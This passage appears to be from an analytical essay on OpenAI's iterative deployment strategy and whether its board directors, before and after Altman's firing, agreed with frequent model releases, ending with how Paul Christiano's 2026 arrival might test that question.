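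Small steps also limit the size of each mistake. If a company improves its models steadily but releases one only every three years, schools, employers and governments must cope with three years of progress at once. Twelve releases over the same period would give them a chance to react after each one, even if the technology advanced just as far. A director who accepted this argument might see a long delay as a risk to the mission.

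The argument for iterative deployment works best for harms that are visible, limited and reversible. Ten bad medical answers are enough to reveal a problem, but even one successful attack with a biological weapon is too many, so nobody should rely on customers to discover that a model can help with such an attack. Iterative deployment also requires time to learn between releases. OpenAI left about three months between the stages of GPT-2 but 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so outside researchers could hardly have finished studying GPT-5.1 before its replacement arrived. Frequent releases may also speed up AI development, because they earn money and provoke rivals.

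If the directors agreed with OpenAI's approach, we would expect them to have requested few delays, mostly for unusually dangerous models, and managers to have granted them easily. Kolter's testimony to the jury is consistent with that, as is Toner's statement that she and her colleagues did not fire Altman to slow the company down. Fan and Nguyen read the letter from employees who wanted him back as rejecting the charge that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety.

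However, the outside directors cannot have agreed to ChatGPT's launch before they heard of it, and Toner later criticised its effects in print. McCauley expected the stakes to rise and doubted that the board had enough information. The outside directors may have stayed silent about particular releases as much from ignorance as from approval.

Agreement on the later board is harder to interpret, because the firing changed who sat on it. Employees and Microsoft had both given their views on who should join. *Amoral Drift* notes that directors focused on AI safety gave way to mostly senior figures from government and the technology industry. The new directors may sincerely have believed in frequent releases, and they may have been chosen partly for that belief. In that case, profit and competition would have shaped the board's views by influencing who joined it, and no one would later have needed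 to overrule a director.

Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026 makes this easier to test, since he openly doubts that the industry is on track to make AI safe enough. OpenAI's investors and rivals have changed little since he joined, so if the SSC now asks for longer or more frequent delays, the earlier directors' agreement was probably an important reason it had asked for so few.
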